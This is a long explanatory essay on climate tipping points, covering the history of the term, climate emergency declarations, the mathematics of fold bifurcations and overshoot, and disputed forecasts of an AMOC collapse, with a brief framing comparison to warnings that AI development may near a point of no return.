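# Tipping points and climate emergency declarations as ways of making a slow danger urgent, compared with AI warnings of a point of no return

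## How a slow problem comes to be called an emergency

Climate change does most of its damage slowly. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas builds up in the air over decades, the oceans take decades more to warm in response, and the great ice sheets take centuries to melt. People who want governments to act faster have therefore tried to present the danger as imminent, mainly by citing tipping points and by persuading councils and parliaments to declare a climate emergency. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines tipping points as critical thresholds beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Warnings about artificial intelligence have since taken a similar form. Some researchers and company heads say AI development is nearing a point after which people could no longer direct, correct or stop the systems they have built.

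All of these are cases of imminence framing, which means presenting a slow or distant danger as requiring action now, on the ground that a threshold, a deadline or an emergency is near. The term is neutral here, since a frame can be accurate or inaccurate, whether or not it persuades anyone.

A harm that accumulates gives people few occasions to act on it. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) report in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that, according to social psychology research, people are most likely to act in advance against threats they see as fairly certain and close in space and time. Gradual warming fits this description poorly because each year differs little from the last and ordinary weather hides much of the difference.

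Warming also lags behind the greenhouse gases that cause it. Hansen (2005), of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, calculated in *Is There Still Time to Avoid ‘Dangerous Anthropogenic Interference’ with Global Climate?* that the world had warmed by 0.7 °C since 1880 and that another 0.6 °C was "in the pipeline", because the planet was still taking in more energy than it gave off. Avoiding a level of warming considered dangerous therefore requires acting well before temperatures reach it, when the danger is still hard to see.

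Even the standard graphs can make climate change look gradual. The British Earth system scientist Timothy Lenton complained about this in *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth*, which he wrote for ENN in about 2007. IPCC projections tend to show global averages, smoothed over long periods and sometimes over many model runs, and he said this hides any sudden regional change. He added that many people, including policy makers, struggle to consider the world beyond their own lifetimes.

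Imminence framing presents a gradually worsening problem as urgent. A threshold marks a point that can be crossed, a date sets a deadline, and an emergency declaration moves the issue into a category that institutions already prioritize.

### Large, near, and nearly too late

Arguments for urgency often conflate three claims: that a danger is large, that it is near, and that the time for preventing it is nearly over. The Greenland ice sheet shows that some of these can be true while others are not. By the estimates Lenton gave in the ENN article, the ice holds enough water to raise the sea by seven metres, so the danger is large. It would take at least 300 years to melt, and perhaps 1,000, so most of the harm is not near. But the warming that would commit the ice to melting might be only 1 to 2 °C above the temperature when the article was written, which the world could well reach this century.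 It could therefore become too late to prevent the loss many generations before the loss is complete.

A point of no return is the moment after which a stated set of actions can no longer prevent an outcome. The actions need to be specified because more drastic measures may still prevent the crossing of a threshold when emission cuts alone no longer can.

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. The amount of ice bears on how large the danger is, and the speed of melting bears on how near it is. Whether time is short depends on where the threshold lies and how fast emissions could fall. Campaigners who say there are ten years left usually mean that the opportunity to act will close in ten years, but listeners can easily think they mean the disaster will arrive then. The size of the danger also depends partly on its speed. Kopp and colleagues point out that a sea level rise of several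 metres over many centuries is far less dramatic than the same rise over one or two, because people can adapt to the slower rise.

### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

The phrase "tipping point" was first used literally, for something about to fall over. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* cites an 1894 California newspaper account of strikers lifting a car almost to its tipping point. The figurative sense that caught on in the late 1950s concerned race and housing in American cities.

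The political scientist Morton Grodzins set out the idea of a tipping point in *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957) to explain why neighbourhoods that became racially mixed seldom stayed mixed. He wrote that white residents who would accept a few Black neighbours began to leave once the Black share of a building or district passed a critical level. He called this level the "tip point" and said it varied from place to place. Estate agents already talked among themselves of "tipping a building", and Quaker developers near Philadelphia kept their estates mixed by limiting the number of Black buyers. Suburbs shut Black families out, which concentrated them in the few districts open to them, and Grodzins thought fewer areas would tip if people could live wherever their incomes allowed.

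In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) looked for a mechanism by which individuals' separate choices add up to a pattern that none of them may have intended. In one experiment, he wrote out a random line of 35 stars and 35 zeros, representing people of two kinds, and supposed that each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. Those who were discontented moved, each move changed the neighbourhood for others, and the line ended up more separated than anyone required. He found that the general result holds even if everyone prefers a mixed area, provided that each person has some limit to how small a minority they are willing to be in.

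When Schelling applied the analysis to neighbourhood tipping, he was less sure of the "point" than later users of the phrase have been. He wrote that few of his diagrams made clear what one would want to call the tipping point. If most white Americans could tolerate a neighbourhood that was 20 per cent Black, tipping would tend to happen at a very different figure, because the least tolerant leave first and their departure changes the proportions for those who remain. What follows depends on the whole spread of tolerance and on who is waiting to move in. Expectations can also make the change happen sooner. In a neighbourhood of about 700 houses studied in the 1950s, the sale of a third house to a Black family convinced everyone that the area was going to become mixed. People who foresee the process and leave early help to produce it, whereas forecasting that an ice sheet will melt does not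 make it melt.

American neighbourhoods may not have behaved this way. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested Schelling's model on census data for 1970 to 2000 and found that it largely failed, because white residents left mostly white areas in greater numbers than they left mixed ones.

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the phrase with his book *The Tipping Point* in 2000. He had covered the AIDS epidemic for the *Washington Post*, and he told BookBrowse in an interview that the term came from the study of epidemics. He used it mostly in a hopeful sense. *The tipping point trend in climate change communication* (Russill and Nyssa, 2009) describes his main example, the fall of crime in New York, which he credited to small measures such as cleaning off graffiti and policing subway turnstiles. He argued that ideas and habits spread like viruses, so a slight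 push in the right place can change a whole society. Grodzins had used the term for a process that residents seemed unable to stop, but Gladwell's readers learned to think of tipping as something they might bring about.

Both senses passed into climate science. On 6 December 2005 Hansen told the American Geophysical Union that the climate "is nearing, but has not passed, a tipping point", beyond which far-reaching and undesirable changes would be impossible to avoid. His chief example was the breakup of ice sheets. Meltwater runs down to the base of an ice sheet and lubricates it, while a warmer ocean thins the floating shelves that hold it back. At first extra snowfall nearly makes up for the losses, so the sea rises slowly, but in time these processes reinforce one another (a self-amplifying feedback) and the ice breaks up fast. Hansen also gave a near date, arguing that power plants and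 other infrastructure that might be built within a decade would make it impractical to keep further warming below 1 °C.

Hansen openly wanted to convey urgency. The IPCC's usual diagram of climate risks, in which colours deepen as the temperature rises, struck him as "a fuzzy concept that discourages action". According to Russill and Nyssa, he had already tried the metaphors of a slippery slope, a Faustian bargain and a time bomb. When a referee later questioned "tipping point" in one of his papers, Hansen defended it partly as sound physics, since a system can reach a state in which a little more warming changes it greatly, and partly because the phrase helped the public understand why the matter was urgent. He also used the idea in Gladwell's sense when he testified on a proposed coal plant in Iowa, arguing that refusing the plant could tip public policy in a new direction, although one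 plant makes almost no difference to the world's temperature.

Lenton and the German physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber had convened a workshop on the subject in Berlin two months before Hansen's lecture. In a 2007 commentary, which Kopp and colleagues quote, they applied the term to policy, making the threshold a test for plans as well as a warning. They argued that governments could rule out any climate strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of a tipping point, and that climate policy would itself have to tip the economy away from carbon.

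The scientific paper that followed, *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008), introduced "tipping element" as a name for a large part of the Earth system that may pass a tipping point. The new term distinguished the part that tips from the threshold at which it tips. According to Lenton's ENN article, the part must be at least about 1,000 kilometres across, and whatever drives it must be combinable into a single control, such as local temperature. That control must have a critical value from which a small nudge eventually makes a qualitative difference. Because the difference only has to appear eventually, the change need not be abrupt, and it may even be reversible. Lenton compared some cases to a train passing over railway points, where a slight shift sends it to a different destination much later.

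To pick out the elements that mattered for policy, the team added conditions about people. Decisions made within a "political time horizon" of 100 years must be able to determine whether the system reaches its critical value. The change must be apparent within an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 years, and a significant number of people must care about the result. A system can therefore qualify even if its worst effects are centuries away. The team's motives were also partly political. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, a press release on the paper, includes the team's warning that smooth projections may lull society into "a false sense of security". The paper also cited a growing political demand for reasons to set binding temperature targets.

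### Declaring an emergency

Campaigners and politicians, more than scientists, pressed the case for calling climate change an emergency. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, called it one in 2007 after a visit to Antarctica. The Australian writers David Spratt and Philip Sutton argued in *Climate Code Red* (2008) that governments should declare a state of emergency to break with business as usual, and a network of local climate groups in Australia took up the demand. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) recounts this history and dates the first declaration by a city to 5 December 2016, in Darebin, a municipality in Melbourne.

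Two years later, at the end of 2018, only 26 local governments had made a declaration. The number reached 368 by June 2019 and 919 by that December, and 445 of the first thousand were in Britain. The rise followed an IPCC report of October 2018 on 1.5 °C of warming and coincided with the growth of two protest movements, Extinction Rebellion and the school strikers of Fridays for Future. Declarations have spread more slowly since then. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*, a campaign page written after May 2025, counts more than 2,300 jurisdictions in 40 countries.

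"Emergency" is an odd word for climate change, as Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues notice. Dictionaries and UN agencies define an emergency as sudden and usually unforeseen, but a world conference had called for urgent action on man-made climate change back in 1979. The word fits better if it emphasizes time pressure and a period when people can still prevent a disaster. Declaring an emergency in this sense mainly means asserting that it is nearly too late for prevention, and it need not imply that the worst harm is close.

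### Words that make a threat, and events that reveal one

Political scientists use the theory of securitisation to explain what such a declaration does. Securitisation is the process by which a speaker persuades an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998, and Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues apply it to the councils. It rests on the philosopher John Austin's observation that some utterances do things as well as state things, in the way that a promise creates an obligation. Calling something a threat to survival is an act of this kind, but it remains only an attempt if the audience does not accept the claim or if nobody then takes emergency action.

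The theory leaves aside whether a threat is real, so a government can securitise an imaginary danger or fail to securitise a real one. Its followers also worry about what happens when securitisation succeeds, because an audience that accepts a threat to survival may accept undemocratic measures against it, and governments have used states of emergency to justify harsh rule in wars and uprisings. Climate emergency declarations usually don't confer the legal powers of a state of emergency. A council that makes one uses the language of securitisation, but whether exceptional measures follow depends on what it does later.

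A disaster such as a flood or a wildfire can also act as a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem and opens a chance for policy change. In a 1998 paper that Kopp and colleagues draw on, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how such events affect the political agenda. A focusing event gives an opening to people who already have a remedy prepared, but does not produce a policy by itself. Kopp and colleagues argue that a climate tipping point is poorly suited to this role because it is abstract and hard to recognise even while it is under way. They expect measures against rapid ice loss, for instance, to follow severe coastal floods, as part of coastal planning.

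They infer this from general research on policy and present it as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, action on any danger with a long lag between cause and harm may come too late. The flood that persuades a city to act may come decades after the warming that committed the ice to melt, when the city can still build walls but can no longer stop the melting.

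## What the mathematics says about a point of no return

Warming can commit an ice sheet to melting long before most of the ice melts. A simple equation for a system that amplifies its own changes reproduces this kind of lag. It shows why such a system has a threshold, how long the system takes to change after crossing it, and when it is still possible to turn back.

### How a stable state disappears

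A feedback can amplify a change without making it run away. *Runaway Climate*, a draft book chapter (Hansen 2026), gives a simple case. Suppose carbon dioxide warms the air, the warmer air holds more water vapour, and the vapour adds half as much warming again. That extra warming adds a further quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and the total comes to twice the direct warming. If each unit of change causes g more units, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original change. Hansen puts g for the present climate at 0.7 to 0.75, which is higher than the IPCC's best estimate implies. On his figures, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.2 °C without feedbacks and by 4 to 4.8 °C with them. The feedbacks add a lot of warming, but it still stops, because change sustains itself only when g reaches 1. The same condition applies to feedback in AI research.

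Even a runaway change ends somewhere. When the Sun was weaker, sea ice several times spread far enough towards the tropics for g to reach 1, and the planet froze over. Volcanic carbon dioxide eventually melted the ice near the equator, and warming then ran away in the other direction until too little sea ice was left to sustain it. A system that leaves one resting state and settles in another has two stable states. One of the simplest equations with this property is

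dx/dt = x − x³ + F

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and F is the outside pressure on it, which climate scientists call the forcing. The first term is the feedback, which pushes x away from zero faster the further it is from zero. The second term opposes the first and outweighs it once x is large.

With no outside pressure, x can rest at −1, 0 or 1, because dx/dt is zero there. A small disturbance dies away at −1 and 1. At 0 it grows, as with a ball balanced on a hilltop, so the system never stays there in practice. The middle state is the boundary between the other two, since x moves to −1 from any starting point below 0 and to 1 from any starting point above it.

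Let the lower state stand for present conditions. As F increases, all three resting points move:

| Pressure F | Lower state (stable) | Middle state (unstable) | Upper state (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 (the two have met) | −0.58 (the two have met) | 1.15 |
| 0.395 | none | none | 1.16 |

The lower and middle states meet when F = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, and neither exists above that value. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Raising F from 0 to 0.38 moves the system only from −1 to −0.63, but raising F from 0.38 to 0.39 eventually moves the system to 1.16.

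Returning F to 0.38 does not bring the system back. The upper state still exists at that pressure, and even at zero, so x stays up until F falls below −0.385. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes it in shallow lakes. Once nutrients have turned a lake murky, it usually clears only if the supply of nutrients falls far below the level that clouded it, or if people remove the sediment.

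### The slow passage

If F rises to 0.395, 0.01 above the threshold, and stays there, the lower state no longer exists. Near where it vanished, the terms of the equation still almost cancel, so x slows to 0.01 per time unit. Later in the transition, it reaches a speed of 0.78.

The length of the delay follows from the shape of the equation near x = −0.58. Write r for the excess of F over the threshold and y for the distance of x from −0.58. For small y the speed is close to r + 1.73y², where 1.73 is the square root of 3. Adding up the time that x needs to cross this region gives

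time ≈ π / √(1.73 r)

For an excess of 0.01 the passage takes about 24 time units, and for 0.04 it takes about 12. Half of the 24 units pass while x moves only from −0.65 to −0.50. Before the pressure rose, any small disturbance would have shrunk by nearly two thirds in half a time unit, so the delay is very long by comparison. A time unit would be far longer for an ice sheet than for a forest.

Specialists call the slow region the "ghost" of the vanished state, a term that *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) explains with an equation of the same type. Someone watching only x would see little change for most of the passage and could reasonably think the system had withstood the extra pressure.

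*Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (Kuehn, 2008) shows that the delay grows as one over the square root of the excess at any ordinary smooth fold, however many variables the system has. Other thresholds follow different rules. If the speed near the bottleneck depends on the fourth power of the distance, an excess 10,000 times smaller makes the delay 1,000 times longer, compared with 100 times at an ordinary fold. In some equations with a sharp cusp at the threshold, the delay stays short however small the excess is. The figures of 24 and 12 therefore illustrate a common case and don't apply to every system with a threshold.

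### Going over and coming back

If F drops below the threshold during the delay, the lower and middle states reappear. Suppose x has risen to −0.4 when F falls to 0.3. The middle state is then at −0.34, and because x is still below it, the system returns to the lower state at −0.79. F can therefore cross the threshold without the system tipping.

Whether a system that has reached x = −0.2 is past the point of no return depends on how much the pressure F is cut. If F falls to 0.3, x is already above the middle state and goes on to the upper one. If F falls at once to zero, the middle state is at 0, so x is below it and the system recovers.

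Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how far and for how long a system can overshoot a threshold without tipping. They considered a pressure that rises slowly past a fold, peaks and falls again in a smooth arc. The system avoids tipping if the height of the peak above the threshold, multiplied by the square of the time spent above it, stays under a limit that depends on the system. An overshoot that lasts twice as long can therefore be only a quarter as high. Applied to the equation here, their rule allows an overshoot that peaks 0.01 above the threshold to last about 15 time units, and one that peaks 0.04 above it to last about 7.6.

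They checked the rule on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, in which the pressure is the share of sunlight that the region reflects. The monsoon could survive up to about 30 years above the threshold when the peak was 0.005 above it, but only about 15 years when the peak was 0.02 above it. The rule was most accurate for small overshoots, which its derivation assumes.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in a Changing Climate*, applied the idea to four simple climate models, in which warming peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. One was a model of the AMOC, the Atlantic current system, with an assumed threshold of 4 °C. When warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle, the circulation permanently lost more than three quarters of its strength. With a higher peak of 6 °C, it weakened but then recovered, because warming settled sooner,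 within 1,150 years.

In the four models, ice caps and the AMOC could stay over their thresholds for centuries without tipping, but the monsoon and the Amazon forest could do so only for decades or even years. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that for a slow system the point of no return lies beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on how quickly the system responds, how fast people can bring warming down, and the level at which warming settles. The technology to cool the planet as fast as some of the safe paths require may not exist.

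These models were deliberately simple. The team assumed the thresholds and tested each element alone, although one element that tips could lower the threshold of another. A later paper, *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025), covers more elements but keeps some of the same limits. It combines the overshoot rule with published estimates of thresholds and response times, and finds that 4–7 elements would probably tip eventually if warming stabilized at 2 °C. If warming peaked at 2 °C but spent only 100 years above 1.5 °C, the range fell to 2–4. For a 3 °C peak, the same time limit reduced the most likely number from 8–11 to 4. If warming peaked under 2.5 °C and spent less than 30 years above 1.5 °C, the world might avoid tipping any of the elements.

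Those results depend on each element having a fold, which may not be true. The calculation also leaves out how elements affect one another, and it does not show whether carbon removal could produce the more favourable paths.

People can draw opposite lessons from this work. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, who worked on the 2021 study, said it meant that there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change. The researcher Steven Lade worried that readers would think they could put off action for a century or more. The rule gives little reason to wait. It squares the time spent above the threshold, so delay uses up the allowance quickly, and the fast elements have hardly any allowance to begin with.

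### A tipping level and a point of no return

*Target Atmospheric CO2*, a 2008 paper by Hansen, Sato and colleagues, separated the two ideas well before these calculations. It defined a tipping level as the climate forcing that leads to a particular consequence if sustained long enough, and a point of no return as a state of the climate beyond which the consequence is inevitable, even if the forcing is reduced. In the equation, the tipping level is F = 0.385 and the point of no return is a value of x.

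They argued that the tipping level is easier to estimate, because records of past climates show where ice and sea level ended up under sustained forcings. But it does not show how large or how long an overshoot can safely be. Estimating that requires knowing how the system moves when it is out of balance, and they thought existing models responded more slowly than real ice sheets and sea ice.

The distinction was central to their case for haste. They thought the safe long-term level of carbon dioxide was 350 parts per million at most, and it already stood at 385. Even if countries stopped releasing carbon dioxide from coal by 2030, the level would stay above 350 for more than two centuries. Storing carbon in forests and soils as well could bring it back to 350 late this century, after about 100 years of overshoot. They argued for acting soon to shorten the overshoot, because one lasting centuries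 would let heat reach so deep into the ocean that the world would be unlikely to recover without suffering something like ice sheet collapse.

Hansen now prefers "point of no return" to "tipping point" for ice sheets, because other scientists apply "tipping point" to many changes that would reverse if the forcing were removed. He also writes that the danger is "not a reason to panic", since the climate's slow response leaves time to act. But his 2008 definition does not specify how far the forcing falls, and the size of that fall decided the outcome in the example of x = −0.2.

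A claim that the world has passed a tipping level can rest largely on evidence about past climates. It is much harder to show that the point of no return is near, because that also requires evidence of the system's current state and how fast it is changing.

### Tipping below the threshold

A system can also tip when the pressure on it never reaches the level at which its stable state disappears. This can happen when the pressure changes faster than some critical rate, even if the total change is small (Ritchie, 2023, *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*).

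The equation above cannot tip like this when F rises and stops short of the threshold, because its starting point at −1 is always below the middle state, which never drops under −0.58. Rate-induced tipping needs a system whose stable state and boundary move together, so that the boundary can pass the stable state's original position. *To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) describes such a system. It starts at a stable state of 3, with the boundary at 1 and a second stable state at 0. When the pressure rises from 0 to 0.7, well short of the fold at 1, the stable state moves up to 4.65 and the boundary to 3.55. If the rise takes 200 time units, the system stays close to the moving stable state. If it takes about 143, the boundary overtakes the system, which then falls to 0.

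The final pressure was the same in both cases. A policy that limits the eventual level of warming but not its speed would not protect against this kind of tipping. There are signs of this in larger models too. In simulations that Börner and Dijkstra examined, the AMOC collapsed when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year and survived when it rose by 0.5.

Random variation is the other way a system can tip. As the table above shows, the distance between the lower state and the boundary shrinks from 1 with no pressure to 0.45 when F is 0.3 and 0.11 when F is 0.38. When the gap is narrow, a run of unusual weather can push a system across it even though the average pressure has not changed. In Börner and Dijkstra's example, random disturbances tipped the system while the pressure stayed constant at 0.22, less than a quarter of the way to the fold.

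Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber found that with random disturbances there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe overshoot paths. Instead, the probability of tipping rises with the height of the peak and the time spent near or above the threshold. A date after which it is "too late" therefore has an exact meaning only if someone first chooses how much risk is acceptable.

As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. In the equation, the rate of recovery drops from 2 with no pressure to 0.86 when F is 0.3 and 0.19 when F is 0.38. Scientists look for this slowing in climate and ecosystem measurements. But Abrams and colleagues point out that neither rate-induced nor noise-induced tipping produces the signal, so its absence does not show that a system is safe.

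### Disagreement over the definition

With this many routes to tipping, scientists have not agreed on what the term covers. The IPCC's phrase "often abruptly and/or irreversibly" means that tipping is usually abrupt, irreversible or both, but doesn't have to be either. "Tipping point" originally meant a threshold, but many authors now use it for the transition itself. Börner and Dijkstra think this encourages the mistaken belief that a system tips as soon as it crosses the threshold.

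Abrams and colleagues keep the word "point" and require three properties: a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system does not go back by itself when the pressure returns to the level at which it tipped. They prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility" because outside help can undo some changes, as when engineers restart a failed power grid. Their test excludes some popular examples, such as smartphones, which spread through network effects and became hard to give up, but without a sharp threshold. Abrams and colleagues also exclude gradual global warming because, they argue, it lacks self-reinforcing feedbacks. That is right only if "self-reinforcing" is used in the strict sense of a gain of at least 1, since warming does amplify itself through water vapour.

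They also object to quoting a threshold as one number. The share of the Amazon that loggers and farmers can clear before the forest dies back is often given as 40 per cent, but it depends on temperature, rainfall, fire and carbon dioxide. The forest might survive 50 per cent clearance in one climate and collapse at 20 per cent in another. With two such factors the threshold is a line, with three it is a surface, and it moves as the other conditions change. This makes a precise countdown harder to defend. It also gives people more ways to stay on the safe side, because less clearing can make up for some warming.

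Börner and Dijkstra define a tipping event, rather than a tipping point, as "a persistent nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback process". To test for one, they fit a simple model in which the system's response is proportional to the pressure on it, with some lag. The system may have tipped if it follows that model, then departs from it, then settles into a different regime for at least as long as the transition took. Before calling this a tipping event, researchers must also trace the departure to a particular feedback.

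The definition drops both abruptness and irreversibility as criteria. Ice sheets are now losing mass quickly by geological standards but slowly compared with the rise in greenhouse gases, so whether the loss is abrupt depends on the timescale used. An abrupt change can also be merely a proportionate response to an abrupt pressure. Even a system with no tipping point can lag behind when the pressure reverses, and nobody can confirm that a change is irreversible until the pressure has been reversed. A steep change that would undo itself if the pressure fell can therefore count as tipping for Börner and Dijkstra, but it fails the persistence test that Abrams and colleagues apply.

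The newer definition is easier to check against data, but researchers can apply it only after the system has settled down, so it cannot by itself supply a warning. The result also depends on the simple model chosen for comparison. When Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on the AMOC simulations, a model that allowed for swings lasting centuries correctly separated the runs that tipped from those that did not, but one limited to swings of a few decades failed.

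Börner and Dijkstra press for a clear definition partly because of what happened to catastrophe theory. In the 1970s the French mathematician René Thom became famous for his work on how smooth changes in a controlling factor can produce sudden jumps. Enthusiasts applied it to biology, economics, psychology and linguistics. By 1977 critics were complaining that many of these applications had little justification and predicted little, and the theory fell out of favour. Börner and Dijkstra warn that tipping theory could go the same way. It uses closely related mathematics, "tipping point" has also become a metaphor for any large and rapid change, and the theory's assumptions are often hard to test in the systems people care about. The fold bifurcation itself is not in doubt, but researchers need evidence that each ice sheet, forest or current has one, or has some other feedback strong enough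 to carry it into a new state.

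## How close climate thresholds are, from observations and models

The best-known date for crossing a climate threshold is 2057, for the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water at depth. Its collapse would bring severe winters to north-western Europe and damage food and water supplies far beyond it. The date comes from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), who calculated in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* that the AMOC would reach its tipping point around the middle of this century if emissions carried on as they were.

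### From ocean temperatures to a date

Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, too recently for a forecast of this kind, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures since 1870 from the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that tends to cool when the circulation weakens. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the average warming of the world's sea surface.

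They then looked for the slow recovery from disturbances that precedes a fold. When recovery slows, the effects of successive disturbances accumulate, so the record swings more widely (higher variance) and each month resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). Both measures rose above their normal range around 1970.

To estimate a date, they used the equation for a fold. If the random disturbances keep the same strength, the remaining distance to the threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so when the variance has doubled, three quarters of the distance has gone. They assumed that the pressure on the AMOC had risen at a constant rate from some starting year. The best-fitting starting year was 1924, which put the threshold 133 years later, in 2057.

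The range came from a second method, which fits the equation to the whole record at once. The version published in July 2023 gave 2025 to 2095 at 95 per cent confidence, while a preprint three months earlier had given 2034 to 2128. In *Author Correction*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) reported an error in their code, and the second method now gives 2065, with a range of 2037 to 2109.

All these ranges leave out much of the uncertainty. To produce them, the Ditlevsens simulated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted equation and estimated a tipping year from each. This method accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that ocean temperatures are a poor guide to the current. They acknowledged that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work, and that the collapse might be only partial. The estimate also depends heavily on their choices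 about the data. When they subtracted global warming once instead of twice as a check, the estimate moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

Little of this reached the public. The University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that the currents would "completely stop" under continued emissions, and put the collapse between 2025 and 2095 with 95 per cent certainty. Many newspapers picked out 2025. Harmsen (2023), in *The climate scientist's dilemma*, an article for the Danish paper *Weekendavisen*, reports that the siblings Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen spoke to more than 70 journalists. Peter told him they were "a bit sad about 2025", since a collapse that early was extremely unlikely even on their own figures. Susanne thought people had also taken 2057 too literally.

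The AMOC had caused alarm before. In 2005 British oceanographers reported that it had weakened by 30 per cent in half a century, based on five sets of measurements made between 1957 and 2004. Continuous monitoring soon showed that the flow varied so much within a single year that five sets could not establish a trend. In 2015 another team reported a decline ten times faster than models predicted. A year later, researchers who used sea level to extend the record back to the early 1990s found a decline about a quarter as large, too small to count as a long-term trend. Levke Caesar, a climate researcher at the University of Bremen quoted by Harmsen, did not see these episodes as false alarms in the scientific literature. She saw the 2023 paper as a new method that still needed better data.

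### Why the date does not hold

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method on artificial data with known answers. One set came from a system that cannot tip because it has only one stable state. Its average drifted, and its random disturbances became more persistent over time. The method produced a tipping date in every run. It assumes that a threshold lies ahead and estimates only when the system will cross it. On data from a true fold bifurcation with simple disturbances, the method worked well and outperformed two rival methods, but persistent disturbances made its dates too early.

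Real data caused more problems because ships took few temperature readings in the nineteenth century, and each standard dataset fills the gaps differently. Switching datasets moved the AMOC's estimated tipping date from the 2000s to the 3000s. Measuring the current by a different pattern of Atlantic temperatures pushed the date past the year 4700 in one case. Ben-Yami and colleagues found that, among the datasets they compared, only the one the Ditlevsens used showed variance rising over the whole period. Ben-Yami's team attributes at least part of that rise to the gap-filling, which smooths the sparse early decades and so makes the later ones look more variable. When the team included the uncertainties in the data, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to never.

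The assumption of a straight line is also doubtful. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly linearly since 1850, but it would continue to do so only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapid growth in fossil fuel use. Even if the method worked perfectly, the date it gave would therefore apply to that scenario.

The eight-year coding error hardly matters next to a spread of thousands of years, and the date of 2057 is almost useless for judging when the AMOC will tip. The warning signs are more reliable than the date. Autocorrelation and recovery rate are less sensitive to gap-filling than variance is, and an earlier analysis led by Ben-Yami found that they still indicate a loss of stability after allowing for uncertainty in the data. However, the subpolar gyre may be a separate tipping element, so its temperatures could be an early sign of a different and smaller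 change.

Other researchers have looked for signs that depend less on statistics. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated an AMOC collapse in a complex climate model. They found that the amount of fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse. Based on reconstructions of the present ocean, they think the real AMOC is on the way to tipping. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, used a detailed ocean model in which the Gulf Stream drifted north near Cape Hatteras and then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward drift there since 1993, which van Westen and Dijkstra count as indirect evidence that the AMOC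 is weakening now. Direct measurements of the AMOC show only a marginal decline so far.

Some specialists doubt that anyone can yet anticipate a tipping point from observations. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that the studies of early warning signs assume a fold bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears. It is also unclear whether the collapses seen in models are shifts from one stable state to another or long but temporary departures from a single state.

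### What climate models show

In all the main climate models, the AMOC weakens this century. None of the models used for the IPCC's 2021 report showed an abrupt collapse before 2100, and the IPCC judged such a collapse very unlikely. But it lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*.

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected 34 models to extreme increases in greenhouse gases and large additions of fresh water to the North Atlantic. The AMOC weakened but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink elsewhere. For the AMOC to stop completely, the Pacific would have to take over the sinking. A Pacific circulation developed in almost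 all the models, but it was too weak to replace the Atlantic's sinking. This is good evidence against the total shutdown in the Copenhagen press release. It is much less reassuring about the effects on climate, because an AMOC that has lost most of its strength could still severely harm Europe.

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how easily the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would collapse. One of them, *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), uses one model to test whether the speed of warming can trigger a collapse (rate-induced tipping). The circulation stayed stable up to 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose slowly, but collapsed at about 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose about as fast as it has since 2015. During slow warming, the deep ocean becomes less dense along with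 the surface, so northern surface water can still sink. During fast warming, the surface becomes less dense first and the sinking shuts down.
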